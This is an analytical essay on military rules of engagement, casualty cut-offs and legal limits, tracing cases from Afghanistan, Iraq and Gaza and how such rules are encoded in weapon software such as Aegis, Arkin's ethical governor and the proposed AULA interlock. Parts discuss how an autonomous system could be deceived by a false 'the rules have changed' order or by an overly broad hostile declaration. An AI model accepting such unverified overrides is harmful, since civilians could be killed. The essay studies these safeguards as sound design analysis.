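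Felter and Shapiro offer better evidence for the reasoning behind the directives. They cite an April 2010 study by ISAF advisers, who found that attacks on ISAF increased for 14 weeks after it killed civilians. Attacks on ISAF also rose after the Taliban caused civilian casualties, though by much less. In Iraq, a typical incident in which the coalition harmed civilians led to about two extra attacks in an average district over the next two weeks. Iraqis also gave the coalition fewer tips in the week after such an incident.

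One of their examples shows how restraint can benefit troops. In January 2010 a crowd in Helmand province, angry at a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran, threw rocks and bricks at US Marines. Several Marines suffered concussion or other serious injuries. Their rules of engagement would have justified escalating force, but they held back and the crowd eventually dispersed. In the following months the battalion was among the most successful in Afghanistan at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were.

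The benefits and risks of restraint may fall on different people. A patrol that cannot get air support is in danger immediately, while any fall in attacks protects whoever is in the district over the next few months. McChrystal acknowledged in the directive that restraint carried risks for the troops. It is also hard to tell whether the rules were to blame for any single disaster. Air support arrived late at the battle of Ganjgal in September 2009, but an official investigation quoted in Amore (2013) found that inadequate action by battalion-level leaders contributed directly to the deaths.

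### The loosening of 2017

President Trump announced on 21 August 2017 that he would lift restrictions on US forces in Afghanistan. Six weeks later, Defense Secretary James Mattis told Congress about two changes, which Military Times' *Mattis reveals new rules of engagement* (2017) describes. The first let US forces strike the enemy without being close to them or in contact with them. The US commander in Afghanistan could decide to attack Taliban fighters in a training camp or assembly area. The second sent US and allied advisers to lower-level Afghan units. Only advisers could call in air support, so these units could now get it.

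The proximity requirement was a policy restriction, so removing it did not affect the legal duty to take precautions. Mattis said US forces would still do everything "humanly possible" to avoid civilian deaths. If the farm compound were in Afghanistan, the 2017 change would have removed any objection that the mortar crew was too far from friendly troops, but the presence of a family there would still have been grounds for objecting.

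In December 2020 the Costs of War project at Brown University reported that the number of civilians killed in US and coalition air strikes had risen by 330 percent since the rules were loosened, and attributed the rise to that change. The US military rejected the analysis as one-sided and based on disputed data (Gul, 2020, *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties*).

The increase is large, but the new rules are not the only possible cause. Placing advisers with more Afghan units would have produced more requests for strikes even under the old proximity rule. Mattis also told the Senate Armed Services Committee that more than 3,000 additional US troops were arriving (*Political and Security Situation in Afghanistan*, 2017). The timing of the changes is unclear too. Mattis did not disclose them until October 2017, but US aircraft had already dropped more weapons that August than in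 any month since August 2012, according to Task & Purpose's *What Mattis' new rules of engagement mean for the war in Afghanistan*. To isolate the effect of the proximity rule, a researcher would need to know when it ended and which later strikes it would have prevented, and neither is public.

### The Lorance case

Soldiers may be told that the rules have changed when they have not. First Lieutenant Clint Lorance had been in charge of a US Army platoon in Kandahar province for only a few days when it went on patrol on 2 July 2012. Soldiers testified at his court-martial that he had told the platoon it could now fire on motorcycles on sight. The rules still required a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

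During the patrol, three Afghan men approached on a motorcycle. A soldier fired at them on Lorance's order and missed. The men stopped and got off, and a gunner on one of the platoon's vehicles then killed two of them, again on Lorance's order. In 2013 the court-martial convicted Lorance of offences including two counts of murder. President Trump pardoned him in November 2019.

A platoon leader has no authority to loosen the rules of engagement, but is responsible for passing on changes from above. An invented change would have sounded much like a real one to the soldiers, because lieutenants brief their platoons from memory every day and the soldiers had no message to read or serial number to check. An AI system that accepted spoken updates from its immediate commander could be deceived in the same way. It would need to treat "the rules have changed" as a claim about someone else's decision,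 and look for that decision before relying on the claim.

### US changes in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked "stupid rules of engagement", signalling that he wanted looser rules. Unlike Mattis in 2017, he did not name a restriction that had ended or a commander who had gained new powers. He used the phrase again in March 2026, during the war with Iran, when the 2005 standing instruction was still in place.

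US forces may still have fought Iran under changed rules, because secret supplemental measures could have altered them for that war alone. Those rules could have been looser than the ones for earlier campaigns, or much the same. Hegseth's remarks do not show which, because they do not include a rule to compare with an earlier one.

A speech by the defense secretary may lead commanders to request looser rules, and may make their superiors more willing to agree. But the permissions of a drone crew, and of any software on the drone, do not change until an implementation message arrives.

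## Where rules of engagement are stricter than the law, and where they are not

When Pete Hegseth repeated his attack on "stupid rules of engagement" in March 2026, Human Rights Watch warned the same day that dismissing these rules in public could seem to play down the legal limits that protect civilians, as *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* recounts. Whether loosening a rule threatens those limits depends on the rule. A government can lawfully drop a restriction that goes beyond the law, such as a casualty cut-off of zero. But soldiers have killed people under rules, or what they took to be rules, that allowed more than the law does.

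### Casualty cut-offs in Iraq

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US staff estimated the civilian harm that each planned air strike would cause. According to Human Rights Watch, they used a computer model to help choose the weapon, fuze, angle of attack and time of day likely to harm the fewest civilians. If the estimate was still above 30 civilian casualties, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve the strike.

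Accounts of how this worked differ. The World Socialist Web Site (2003), a strongly anti-war outlet, reported, citing a military briefing, that Rumsfeld received more than 50 such requests and granted them all. Senator John Kerry put the threshold at 50 deaths in a question to the Pentagon, reprinted by Common Dreams (2009). An official at US Central Command, which ran the war, told Human Rights Watch about a list of 24 to 28 targets with high casualty estimates, of which the coalition hit 20.

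Even if Rumsfeld never refused a request, the cut-off probably influenced strikes that never reached him. Staff have a good reason to look for a smaller bomb if it means they don't have to ask the defense secretary for permission. The Central Command official said that planners had started with over 11,000 aim points, then dropped many and reduced the expected harm from many others.

The cut-off gave little protection when the estimates were poor. US forces launched 50 hastily planned air strikes at Iraqi leaders and killed none of their targets. Human Rights Watch investigated four of those strikes, which killed 42 civilians. A Defense Department source told the group that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all the leadership strikes because it thought there was no time. Planners located some leaders by their satellite phones, which gave positions accurate only to within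 100 metres. The caller could have been anywhere within about 31,400 square metres, so staff could not tell which nearby civilians to count. A program that treated a missing estimate as zero would have allowed such a strike.

By 2008 the US cut-off had dropped below 30, according to an analyst quoted in The Washington Times (2008), but military officials would not tell him the exact number. As an exception, leaked rules described in the same article let commanders of troops facing or engaging the enemy order any "proportional" strike. During the war against Islamic State, the US commander in Iraq and Syria gained the power to approve, without asking Central Command, strikes expected to kill up to 10 civilians. Common Dreams (2016), citing USA Today, described this as a loosening that began in autumn 2015.

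### Israel's thresholds after 7 October 2023

Hamas-led gunmen killed 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took more than 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, Israel's military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each air strike. The New York Times revealed the order in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

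According to The Jerusalem Post, the order let the military attack fighters at home among their families, whereas it had previously attacked them only when they were alone outside. The newspaper also reports that in earlier wars with Hamas, officers could approve air strikes only if they knew that no civilians would die. Israeli air strikes killed many civilians in those wars too, so there must have been exceptions or many wrong estimates.

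The military also removed a daily limit on the number of civilians its strikes could endanger, Country News reported. On a few occasions, senior commanders approved strikes they knew would each put more than 100 civilians at risk, according to the New York Times investigation. Officers used a crude statistical model to estimate how many civilians were near a target. From November 2023 the military halved the limit for low-level targets, according to Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*.

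Country News also reports the response of Israel's military, which accepted that it had changed its rules after 7 October but insisted that its forces had fought lawfully throughout.

Israel's two statements are compatible, because raising a cut-off does not in itself break the law. But the second is true only if officers still judged whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive for each target, and killing one low-ranking fighter would rarely justify 20 civilian deaths. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. This is evidence that strikes with high death tolls were common, but it doesn't show which were unlawful, because that depends on what each attacker knew beforehand and expected to gain.

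The cut-offs also differ in who could approve a strike without asking a superior.

| Force and period | Expected civilian harm allowed without higher approval | Who could approve it |
|---|---|---|
| US, Iraq, 2003 | Up to 30 casualties (50 deaths in Kerry's account) | Commanders below the defense secretary |
| US, Iraq and Syria, from autumn 2015 | Up to 10 deaths | The US commander of the war, a lieutenant general |
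| Israel, Gaza, from 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 deaths | Mid-ranking officers |

### Why a cut-off is not the proportionality test

A cut-off depends only on how many civilians an attacker expects to kill. The legal test also includes injuries and damage to civilian property, and it requires comparing all of this harm with the military advantage. One strike can therefore be lawful and another unlawful even if both are expected to kill the same number of civilians.

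Suppose the cut-off is 20, so a strike expected to kill more than 20 civilians needs higher approval. An attacker expects a strike on one lookout in a block of flats to kill 15 civilians, and the enemy can replace the lookout by the evening. The strike is below the cut-off but almost certainly unlawful. Another attacker expects to kill 25 civilians while destroying a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a crowded city. This strike needs higher approval but may well be lawful. Under the duty of precaution, even a strike expected to kill one civilian can be unlawful if the attacker would lose nothing by waiting ten minutes for that person to leave.

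At the farm compound, the cut-off of zero stops a strike that the force's lawyers consider lawful. If the cut-off were 20, the captain could order it without asking the general. Suppose the mortar crew then drives away with its ammunition and leaves behind a broken mortar. The family is still at home, so the estimate is still two deaths, which is under the cut-off of 20. But destroying the broken mortar would bring almost no military advantage, so the strike would be unlawful.

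Commanders use cut-offs because numbers are quick to apply and easy to check. Two lawyers may disagree about whether 31 deaths would be excessive, but they will agree that 31 is above a cut-off of 30. A cut-off is therefore a practical way to decide who should consider a strike. It becomes dangerous when an officer or a programmer uses it to decide whether the strike is lawful.

### Certainty, targets, weapons and approval

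The law sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be that a target is military. *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2021), written by two US military officers, says that under the American approach a soldier could attack after concluding in good faith, from the information available, that a person was taking a direct part in the fighting. The US manual has since added its presumption of civilian status.

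In May 2013 the Obama administration set a stricter standard than the law requires for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones. It required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill any civilians. The legal rule of proportionality allows some expected civilian deaths if the target is valuable enough, but the 2013 standard allowed practically none.

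The standard had an exception for self-defence. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (2019) quotes a 2016 New York Times report that the military had "routinely invoked a built-in exception" for air strikes in self-defence. Some of these strikes helped foreign partners when no Americans were directly at risk. A drone crew could therefore face a much looser standard if its commander described the same strike as self-defence.

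Rules can also prohibit attacks on whole types of target. The 2009 directive in Afghanistan barred ISAF troops from firing on mosques except in self-defence, although a mosque can become a lawful target if fighters use it as a firing position. In Iraq, US orders at one point prohibited direct offensive operations against the lieutenants of one militia.

Policy can also ban weapons that the law allows. The United States has not joined the treaty that prohibits anti-personnel mines, so its own limits on them are policy. In 2014 it barred its forces from using these mines outside the Korean peninsula, in 2020 it lifted the restriction, and in 2022 it restored it. Britain has joined the treaty, so its soldiers are banned from using the mines by law. If the two armies shared one list of forbidden weapons, an American update could delete a rule that the British have no power to waive.

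Finally, a rule can allow an action but reserve the decision for someone senior. Under the standing rules that the Department of Defense (2023) released in redacted form, only the US defense secretary may approve operations to intercept ships at sea, because these operations may infringe on freedom of navigation. A naval captain may therefore have good legal grounds to stop a ship but lack the authority to do it.

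### Operation Iron Triangle

An unlawful rule of engagement gives a soldier no right to kill anyone, but a commander can still issue one, and soldiers can believe it gives them that right.

In May 2006, soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division raided an island in a canal near Samarra, Iraq, that US forces thought was an al-Qaeda training camp. During the raid, called Operation Iron Triangle, the soldiers killed four unarmed Iraqis, including a 70-year-old man. Khatchadourian (2009), writing in the New Yorker, reports that eight men were shot.

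Three of the dead had been in the soldiers' custody. UCMJ Defense's *Iraq murder case sparks dispute over soldiers’ orders* (2006) reproduces a press report of the soldiers' account. By that account, they had detained men who were using two women and a toddler as human shields, and shot three of the men once the women and child were safe. The soldiers said the men had attacked them. They also said in sworn statements that they had orders to "kill all military age males", and a staff sergeant told investigators that this was the rule of engagement for the island. Two of the soldiers later pleaded guilty to murder.

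No commander has the power to make such a rule. A man of military age may be a farmer, and the law protects him unless he takes part in the fighting. Even a lawful rule for attacking al-Qaeda fighters would not have covered the prisoners, because a fighter in custody is no longer a lawful target.

Several soldiers said the order came from Colonel Michael Steele, their brigade commander. Brigadier General Thomas Maffey investigated, and a press story reposted on the forum ShadowSpear quotes his findings. Maffey wrote that people do not become targets merely by being somewhere the commander on the scene considers hostile. He found that Steele's "miscommunication" of the rules contributed to the four deaths, but advised against criminal charges because of Steele's "honest belief" that the rules were correct. The Army formally reprimanded Steele.

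JURIST's *US Army colonel reprimanded for role in deaths of Iraqi civilians* (2007) describes the honest belief as one that the soldiers would face hostile fire. That would be a mistake about the facts on the island, whereas ShadowSpear's version is a mistake about the rules. In either case, a senior officer was sincerely wrong. An AI system that verified Steele's identity and rank but did not check the order against the law would have had no reason to doubt it.

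### Declaring a force hostile

Maffey's finding concerned the limits of a power that US forces do have. Under the US standing rules, once a force is declared hostile, troops may attack its members without first seeing them do anything hostile. The basis for an attack "shifts from conduct to status", according to the US Army chapter in the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020). Troops still may not attack members who are surrendering or who are too wounded or sick to fight.

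Only certain US authorities may declare a force hostile, and a classified appendix identifies them. Maffey's finding implies that a commander on the scene cannot do so by declaring an island hostile. Such an order also covers everyone on the island, because it designates a place rather than a force.

A properly authorised declaration can still be too broad. The US definition of a declared hostile force covers "any civilian, paramilitary or military force", but a state cannot remove civilians' legal protection by declaring them hostile. A declaration that named an entire movement could include teachers and tax clerks who never fight. Lawyers disagree about whether some other people, such as an armed group's cooks, have that protection.

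Even if the declaration is lawful and precise, troops still have to decide whether a particular person belongs to the group. In Iraq and Afghanistan, many fighters wore ordinary clothes. An AI system given a list of hostile forces has the names of organisations, but it still needs evidence that a man on a motorcycle belongs to one of them.

### Hostile intent and taking part in the fighting

If no declaration applies, US troops usually rely on the rules for self-defence. They may use force against someone who commits a hostile act or demonstrates hostile intent, meaning a threat to use force imminently. Under the standing rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and there is no outer time limit. Hostile acts and hostile intent also include force, or the threat of it, meant to impede the mission.

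The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) argues that this definition is too vague and too broad. It is also broader than NATO's, so an American soldier might fire where an ally could not. The clinic examined three kinds of operation in Afghanistan that often involve judging hostile intent: stopping possible threats at checkpoints and convoys, searches including night raids, and air strikes. These operations killed 2,050 civilians from 2008 to 2013, about 70 percent of the civilian deaths that pro-government forces caused. There is no public count of how many of these deaths followed a wrong judgement about intent, so the total does not measure the harm the definition did.

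An Army file summarised in the ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army* shows how little evidence soldiers can have when they judge hostile intent. Near midnight in April 2005, after curfew, a US patrol in Iraq saw a man holding something within sight of a possible roadside bomb. The patrol decided he was showing hostile intent, fired 10 to 12 rounds without a warning and killed him. He may have been about to detonate a bomb or carrying something harmless.

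The law allows attacks on civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, but the US standing rules do not clearly authorise them. Bagwell (2019), a retired US Army lawyer, argues in *Individual Self-Defense in Armed Conflict* that soldiers therefore often call these attacks self-defence, which is the wrong legal term. Bagwell uses three examples of a soldier on trial for murder to distinguish self-defence from lawful attacks on such civilians. Bagwell had earlier made a similar argument with Molly Kovite.

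In the first case, the soldier shot a man in civilian clothes who was planting a roadside bomb. Self-defence under ordinary criminal law fails because the bomb did not put the soldier in immediate danger. The soldier can instead argue that the killing was justified because the man was taking a direct part in hostilities. In the second case, a man in civilian clothes pointed a rifle at the soldier during a conflict with an armed group, and both defences are available. In the third case, a uniformed enemy soldier pointed the rifle during a war between states. The killing is justified, but it is not self-defence in criminal law, because the enemy soldier also had a legal right to shoot.

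All three killings may be lawful, but the choice of terms affects when soldiers have to stop. The Lieber Institute article gives the example of a fighter who has just left a firefight. Self-defence no longer allows an attack on the fighter, but the law on direct participation may. Soldiers who think they can act only in self-defence will hold their fire and believe that the law requires it.

The article criticises a card that US commanders in Iraq issued to more than 150,000 troops in 2007. The card listed people who were committing hostile acts or showing hostile intent, but did not mention declared hostile forces or civilians taking part in hostilities. The article accepts that a commander may choose such a narrow rule, but argues that the rule should say clearly that the limit is policy rather than law.

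Confusion about self-defence can also lead people to excuse too much. *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (Corn, 2016) describes the case of First Lieutenant Michael Behenna, who had orders to release an Iraqi detainee. Instead, he took the man to a remote place in the desert, stripped him and questioned him with a pistol pointed at his head. Behenna said he fired in self-defence after the detainee threw a piece of concrete and lunged for the gun. A court-martial convicted him in 2009, and an appeal court held that he had lost the right to self-defence by unlawfully assaulting the detainee with deadly force.

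Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction. They argued that a service member in a combat zone should not automatically lose the right to self-defence by acting without authority. Corn, then a serving Army lawyer, thought they had misunderstood the law. He partly blamed the standing rules they had trained on throughout their careers, which call self-defence an "inherent right".

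A system that helps select targets would need to record which permission an attack relies on, because each permission ends under different circumstances.

| Basis for the attack | What the attacker must establish | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Declared hostile force | The person belongs to the force | The person surrenders, or is out of the fight through wounds or sickness |
| Direct part in hostilities | The civilian is taking a direct part | The civilian stops taking part, although states disagree about when that is |
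| Self-defence under the US standing rules | A hostile act or hostile intent | The hostile act or intent ends |

### What a permission tells a machine

If a verified message permits a type of strike, an AI system can infer that someone with authority has removed a policy restriction. If lawyers reviewed the rule, the system can also infer that at least some strikes of that type are probably lawful. A system that ignored this information would refer far too many decisions to its commanders.

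The system cannot infer from a rule's legal review that a particular strike is lawful, because the lawyers reviewed the rule before anyone knew who would be near the target. Nor can it treat a rule that does not mention civilian harm as evidence that the harm is acceptable, since drafters normally leave proportionality out. The approval of earlier strikes is also weak evidence that the next one is lawful. Even if Rumsfeld approved more than 50 requests in a row, the next request could have been for an unlawful strike.

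A system also cannot infer that an action is illegal just because the rules of engagement ban it. A drone that called the captain's strike "unlawful" would repeat the mistake that the Lieber Institute article found in the 2007 card.

A system should scrutinize a very broad permission more closely. Suppose the captain, short of time before dusk, tells the drone that everyone in the farm compound is now hostile. Fighters, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, do not count as civilian harm, so the estimate of civilian deaths would fall from two to zero. The strike would then meet the cut-off, and the drone would no longer have to ask the general. The drone can record the captain's statement, but the statement provides no new information about the family.

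## How rules of engagement are put into software

When the captain calls everyone in the farm compound hostile, the drone's software could add them to a list of hostile forces or record the statement as one officer's claim, and the drone's response depends on which it does. The US military has used weapons whose software contains changeable rules since the 1980s. Designs differ in where they store the law and the mission's rules, who can edit each, and what the system does when the two conflict.

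### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against aircraft, missiles, boats and submarines. Operators program its automatic functions by writing "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules about the objects its radar is tracking, and loading them at a console. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) lists the conditions these rules can use, including an object's position, course and speed, whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater, and whether it answers an electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft. An invented example is "if something in the air within 20 miles is flying towards the ship at more than 600 knots and does not answer the signal, treat it as hostile".

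Before a deployment, the crew learns the characteristics of likely threats in the area and writes doctrine statements to match. Crews should update them when the ship moves to another region, because a statement that works well in the open Pacific could match ordinary airliners in the Persian Gulf. Doctrine statements are an early form of changeable engagement rules, but they are not copies of the rules of engagement. A rule of engagement may let the ship fire on anything that shows hostile intent, and the crew has to turn "hostile intent" into ranges, speeds and altitudes.

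None of these conditions measures expected civilian deaths or military advantage, so the captain and crew must apply the law themselves. Aegis can go from detecting a target to launching a missile without human action, but the Navy requires a person to give permission before launch. Crews write this requirement into the doctrine statements, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can also disable the missile launchers. If the statements call for a launch that the captain considers unlawful or outside the rules of engagement, the captain withholds permission, but a switch can't show which of the two reasons applied.

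Operators told Montgomery that they did not trust Aegis to fire unsupervised, partly because they did not understand how the doctrine statements interact. Someone who edits one statement may change what the system does under another without realising it.

Requiring a human's permission to fire can also lead to deaths. Montgomery imagines an American destroyer near a Chinese-held reef, with its Aegis system set up for peacetime so that it needs an operator's permission to fire. Supersonic missiles arrive with less than five seconds' warning, and the ship is lost. The time pressure in this fictional scenario is realistic. The ship has a right to defend itself, but the permission requirement can prevent it from doing so in time, even if no one decided to restrict that right.

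The Army made the opposite choice with its similar Patriot system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when operators let it run automatically and stepped in only if they saw a problem. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed coalition personnel. In the first 30 days of the war, it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace. After the third incident, which killed a Navy pilot, commanders told operators not to use the fully automatic modes.

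Patriot fired on friendly aircraft, which no rule of engagement allowed, because its radar had misidentified them as missiles. The engagement rules worked as written but were applied to false information. A refusal system that relied on the same radar would have approved the same launches.

People make this kind of mistake too. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) blames the commanders' cognitive overload and suggests that better automated data processing might have prevented it.

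Other American weapons store the signatures of permitted targets in a library and do not attack anything that fails to match. The library is a strict allow-list, but it can contain a missile launcher's signature without any information about civilians next to the launcher.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to write the law of armed conflict into a robot's software. He developed the idea in technical reports from 2007 onwards and in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) summarises the moral case that soldiers often break the laws of war, so a robot would only have to obey them better than soldiers do, not perfectly. The robot would feel no anger or fear, and its programmers could make it more cautious about civilian harm.

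Arkin's ethical governor is a checking stage between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the weapon that would carry it out. It tests each proposed use of lethal force against two sets of constraints. Forbidding constraints describe what the robot must not do, such as attack a protected building. Obligating constraints describe the circumstances in which its mission requires it to use force. If F is the set of forbidding constraints and O the set of obligating ones, the condition for permitting a lethal action *a* is:

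permit(*a*) ⇔ [for every *f* in F, *a* does not violate *f*] and [for at least one *o* in O, *o* requires *a*]

A single prohibition stops the robot from firing, but the robot does not fire merely because no prohibition applies. Arkin also required that someone has authorised the robot to use lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, that there is a military need, and that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.

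The governor therefore allows an attack only if a listed reason supports it and no listed constraint forbids it. The forbidding constraints need more careful checking before launch, because the robot may shoot wrongly if one fails to load.

Arkin's design stores constraints from the laws of war in long-term memory, because they rarely change, and constraints from the rules of engagement in short-term memory, which people load for each mission. At the farm compound, the casualty cut-off of zero would be a forbidding constraint in short-term memory. If the general approved the strike, staff could lift that constraint for this one target without changing long-term memory.

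Arkin's design separates the laws of war from the rules of engagement less cleanly in its logic than in its storage. He took prohibitions largely from the laws of war and obligations from the rules of engagement. But rules of engagement mostly give permission, and a robot that treated every permission as an obligation would go looking for mortar crews to attack. The captain's order, or a task in the operations order, would be a better source of obligations.

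When the law and the mission's rules of engagement disagree, the constraint that forbids firing wins, whichever memory it is stored in. This is right whether the rules of engagement demand something illegal or forbid something legal. But because the governor withholds permission to fire in both cases, it also has to report where the constraint came from, so that the captain knows whether the general could change the decision. Arkin's prototype recorded an origin for each constraint, so it had the information for such a report.

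An operator could override the governor by stopping an attack it had permitted or ordering one it had refused. Arkin wanted the system to explain a refusal before the operator overrode it, and the operator to accept responsibility explicitly. The override acted on the governor's final decision, so it could set aside a legal prohibition as easily as a casualty cut-off. A safer version would let the general lift the cut-off but let nobody override the legal prohibitions, although a commander whose robot had mistaken a tank for an ambulance would want some way to correct it.

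Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario an unmanned aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor withheld permission to fire. The scenario resembled a 2006 decision in Afghanistan, when US forces reportedly held fire on a large Taliban funeral because their rules of engagement barred strikes on cemeteries. When the governor was allowed to attack military vehicles, it searched through weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least expected civilian harm.

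These runs showed that the logic worked on the cases its designers had prepared. They did not test whether a robot could tell a fighter from a mourner, because the simulator supplied the identities. People had also set the military value of each target beforehand.

That second omission matters because searching for the least harmful way to hit a target is part of precaution and does not establish that the attack is proportionate. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, concluded that no known governor could judge whether a response was proportional. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) said that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into military AI, and that doing so is arguably impossible.

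Schieman's more general objection is that a computer command specifies an exact condition and an exact action, while a law may be as abstract as a moral principle and apply to countless situations nobody listed. People move between the two so easily that they underestimate the skill involved. The objection is weaker for rules of engagement, because many of them are concrete. "Do not fire within 500 metres of a mosque", for example, is much closer to a computer command than "do not cause excessive harm".

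### Other ways to settle a conflict

Arkin's rule that any prohibition blocks an action is simple, but other researchers have tried more flexible rules. Nallur describes a verified planning system from 2016 for an autonomous aircraft, which chose the plan that violated the fewest ethical concerns, or none if possible. Counting violations would handle military rules poorly, because if a breach of the law and a breach of a policy restriction each counted as one, the aircraft would break one law to avoid breaking two policy restrictions.

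Giving each rule a weight could fix that. In a 2018 experiment, researchers programmed a small humanoid robot with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey orders and must protect itself, in that order. A prediction module gave each expected violation a penalty, with the largest for harm to a human. The robot followed the priorities, but Nallur points out that a small coding error, even a typo, could have reversed them. On a weapon, the same kind of error could rank a diplomat's preference above the protection of a hospital without stopping the code from running.

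### Mission constraints at the Naval Postgraduate School

A US Defense Department directive is more modest than Arkin's approach. Since 2012 it has required designers to make autonomous weapons finish an engagement within a time that fits the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. The 2023 version, which CNAS (2023) annotated, adds geographic limits and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". Paul Scharre, a weapons policy expert at the think tank, noted there that the testing requirement had also softened, from "ensure" that systems behave this way to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

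Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California have worked on writing such limits so that both a commander and a robot can read them. Brutzman (2020) presented the approach to an undersea warfare conference in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*. The approach uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms such as "goal" and "constraint" and how they relate, so that software can check a mission for gaps and contradictions before launch.

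The researchers treat a mission as a chain of goals, each of which can end in success, failure or a breach of a constraint. The planner must specify what the vehicle does after each outcome. Suppose an underwater drone has orders to follow a submarine but must stay out of a neutral country's waters. If the submarine crosses the boundary, the drone follows the instruction the planner wrote for that case, which might be to surface and report, without weighing the value of the chase against the country's neutrality.

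This design does not encode the law separately. People apply the law when they choose the goals and constraints, and they remain responsible for the result. The drone processes a constraint that restates neutrality law in the same way as one that keeps it away from a fishing fleet for the sake of good relations, and the planner can edit both.

With this method, planners have to foresee the situations that matter so that the machine doesn't need to understand proportionality. That is feasible for an undersea search with a few dozen possible endings, but it would be much harder in a village, where a child might walk into the farm compound after the drone has taken the branch marked "attack".

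### AULA

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) makes a much larger proposal. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would attach enforceable legal documents to AI systems in business and government. In the part on defence, each military system would carry its rules of engagement, targeting directives, commander's intent and mission plan as clauses that a legal officer has reviewed and that software can apply.

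A planner would write the mission plan as an ordinary operation order and add coded rules beside the relevant paragraphs. Each rule would state a condition, what the system may or may not do, and whom it must notify. The officer who approves the plan would sign it cryptographically, and the system would record that officer as the person who set its limits. A component called the legal interlock would check each action before the system takes it. The interlock could allow the action, deny it or escalate it to a named person. If it lacked information it needed, it could forward the question to a central server.

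In the paper's fictional example, a search and rescue drone flies through mountains where it will probably lose its data link. Four clauses run on a chip inside the drone and block any manoeuvre outside the plan, with or without a connection. Two more run on the server after the drone reconnects. If headquarters cancels the mission while the drone is out of contact, the cancellation takes effect when the link returns. Even without a link, the drone's authority expires at limits set in the plan. This partly solves the problem of a unit that has missed a change to its rules, because the old rules still expire.

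A different kind of clause, the "legal context clause", cites the statutes, regulations and court decisions that apply to an activity, and the software looks up the version in force at the time. If someone has already turned a provision into code, a rule engine applies it. Otherwise, a program that interprets text or a person assesses it. The record of each decision shows which laws the system used and which version of each.

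This would work better for tax law than for the law of armed conflict. Governments publish statutes in numbered versions, and some offer them in a form that software can retrieve. But customary law, which the United States relies on for its duty of precaution, has no official text or version numbers. Blycha and colleagues report that most projects to turn law into code deal with matters such as benefit eligibility and tax calculation.

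AULA also makes a system's link to a law easier to edit than the law's wording. A mission planner cannot amend the Geneva Conventions, but could leave them out of the legal context clause. The parties to a document can even choose an earlier version of a law. That may be useful in a commercial contract, but in a mission plan the legal officer would have to notice that an earlier version had been chosen.

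If a legal clause conflicts with a mission clause, the outcome depends partly on drafting. Blycha and colleagues warn that when several documents interact, the weight given to each affects the result. Armed forces would need a fixed rule that no mission clause can outweigh a legal prohibition. Existing languages for access rules can let a denial override a permission, so such a rule should be easy to implement for clear prohibitions, such as a ban on a particular weapon.

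Proportionality is not a clear prohibition of this kind, and the paper leaves judgments about proportionality and distinction to the commander and the legal officer. For the most serious attacks, AULA could require both officers to approve through separately run interlocks. The legal officer could then block a strike even if it satisfied every mission clause. In the farm compound case, the legal officer would approve the strike because the force's lawyers think it is lawful. The refusal would come from the general's side, so the captain would know whom to call.

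In AULA, a system cannot give a subordinate system a permission it does not have itself. A component that learns from an officer's past decisions may make the system more cautious but never less. Commanders usually follow a similar rule, under which they may tighten the rules of engagement they receive but not loosen them. General Petraeus's 2010 ban on extra restrictions in Afghanistan was an exception.

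There is still little evidence for AULA. Its developers are running supercomputer simulations that compare the harm AI systems cause with and without it, but have not yet reported results. They have left lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They also note that in June 2026 the White House ordered that the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive be updated within 90 days, and that by November they had seen no public evidence of an update.

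INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* divides editing differently. System architects would encode the basic logic, commanders would set "mission parameters and ethical boundaries", and supervisors in the field could override the system. Letting commanders set both parameters and boundaries is convenient, but some ethical boundaries are also legal limits that commanders may not change.

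### Trained rules and instructed rules

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and many software agents, have no obvious place for a rule. Some of their rules are in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, developers reward the model for refusing certain requests, so that it tends to refuse them later. Other rules are in written instructions, often called a system prompt, from the organisation that deploys the model. The model reads these instructions before it handles a user's request.

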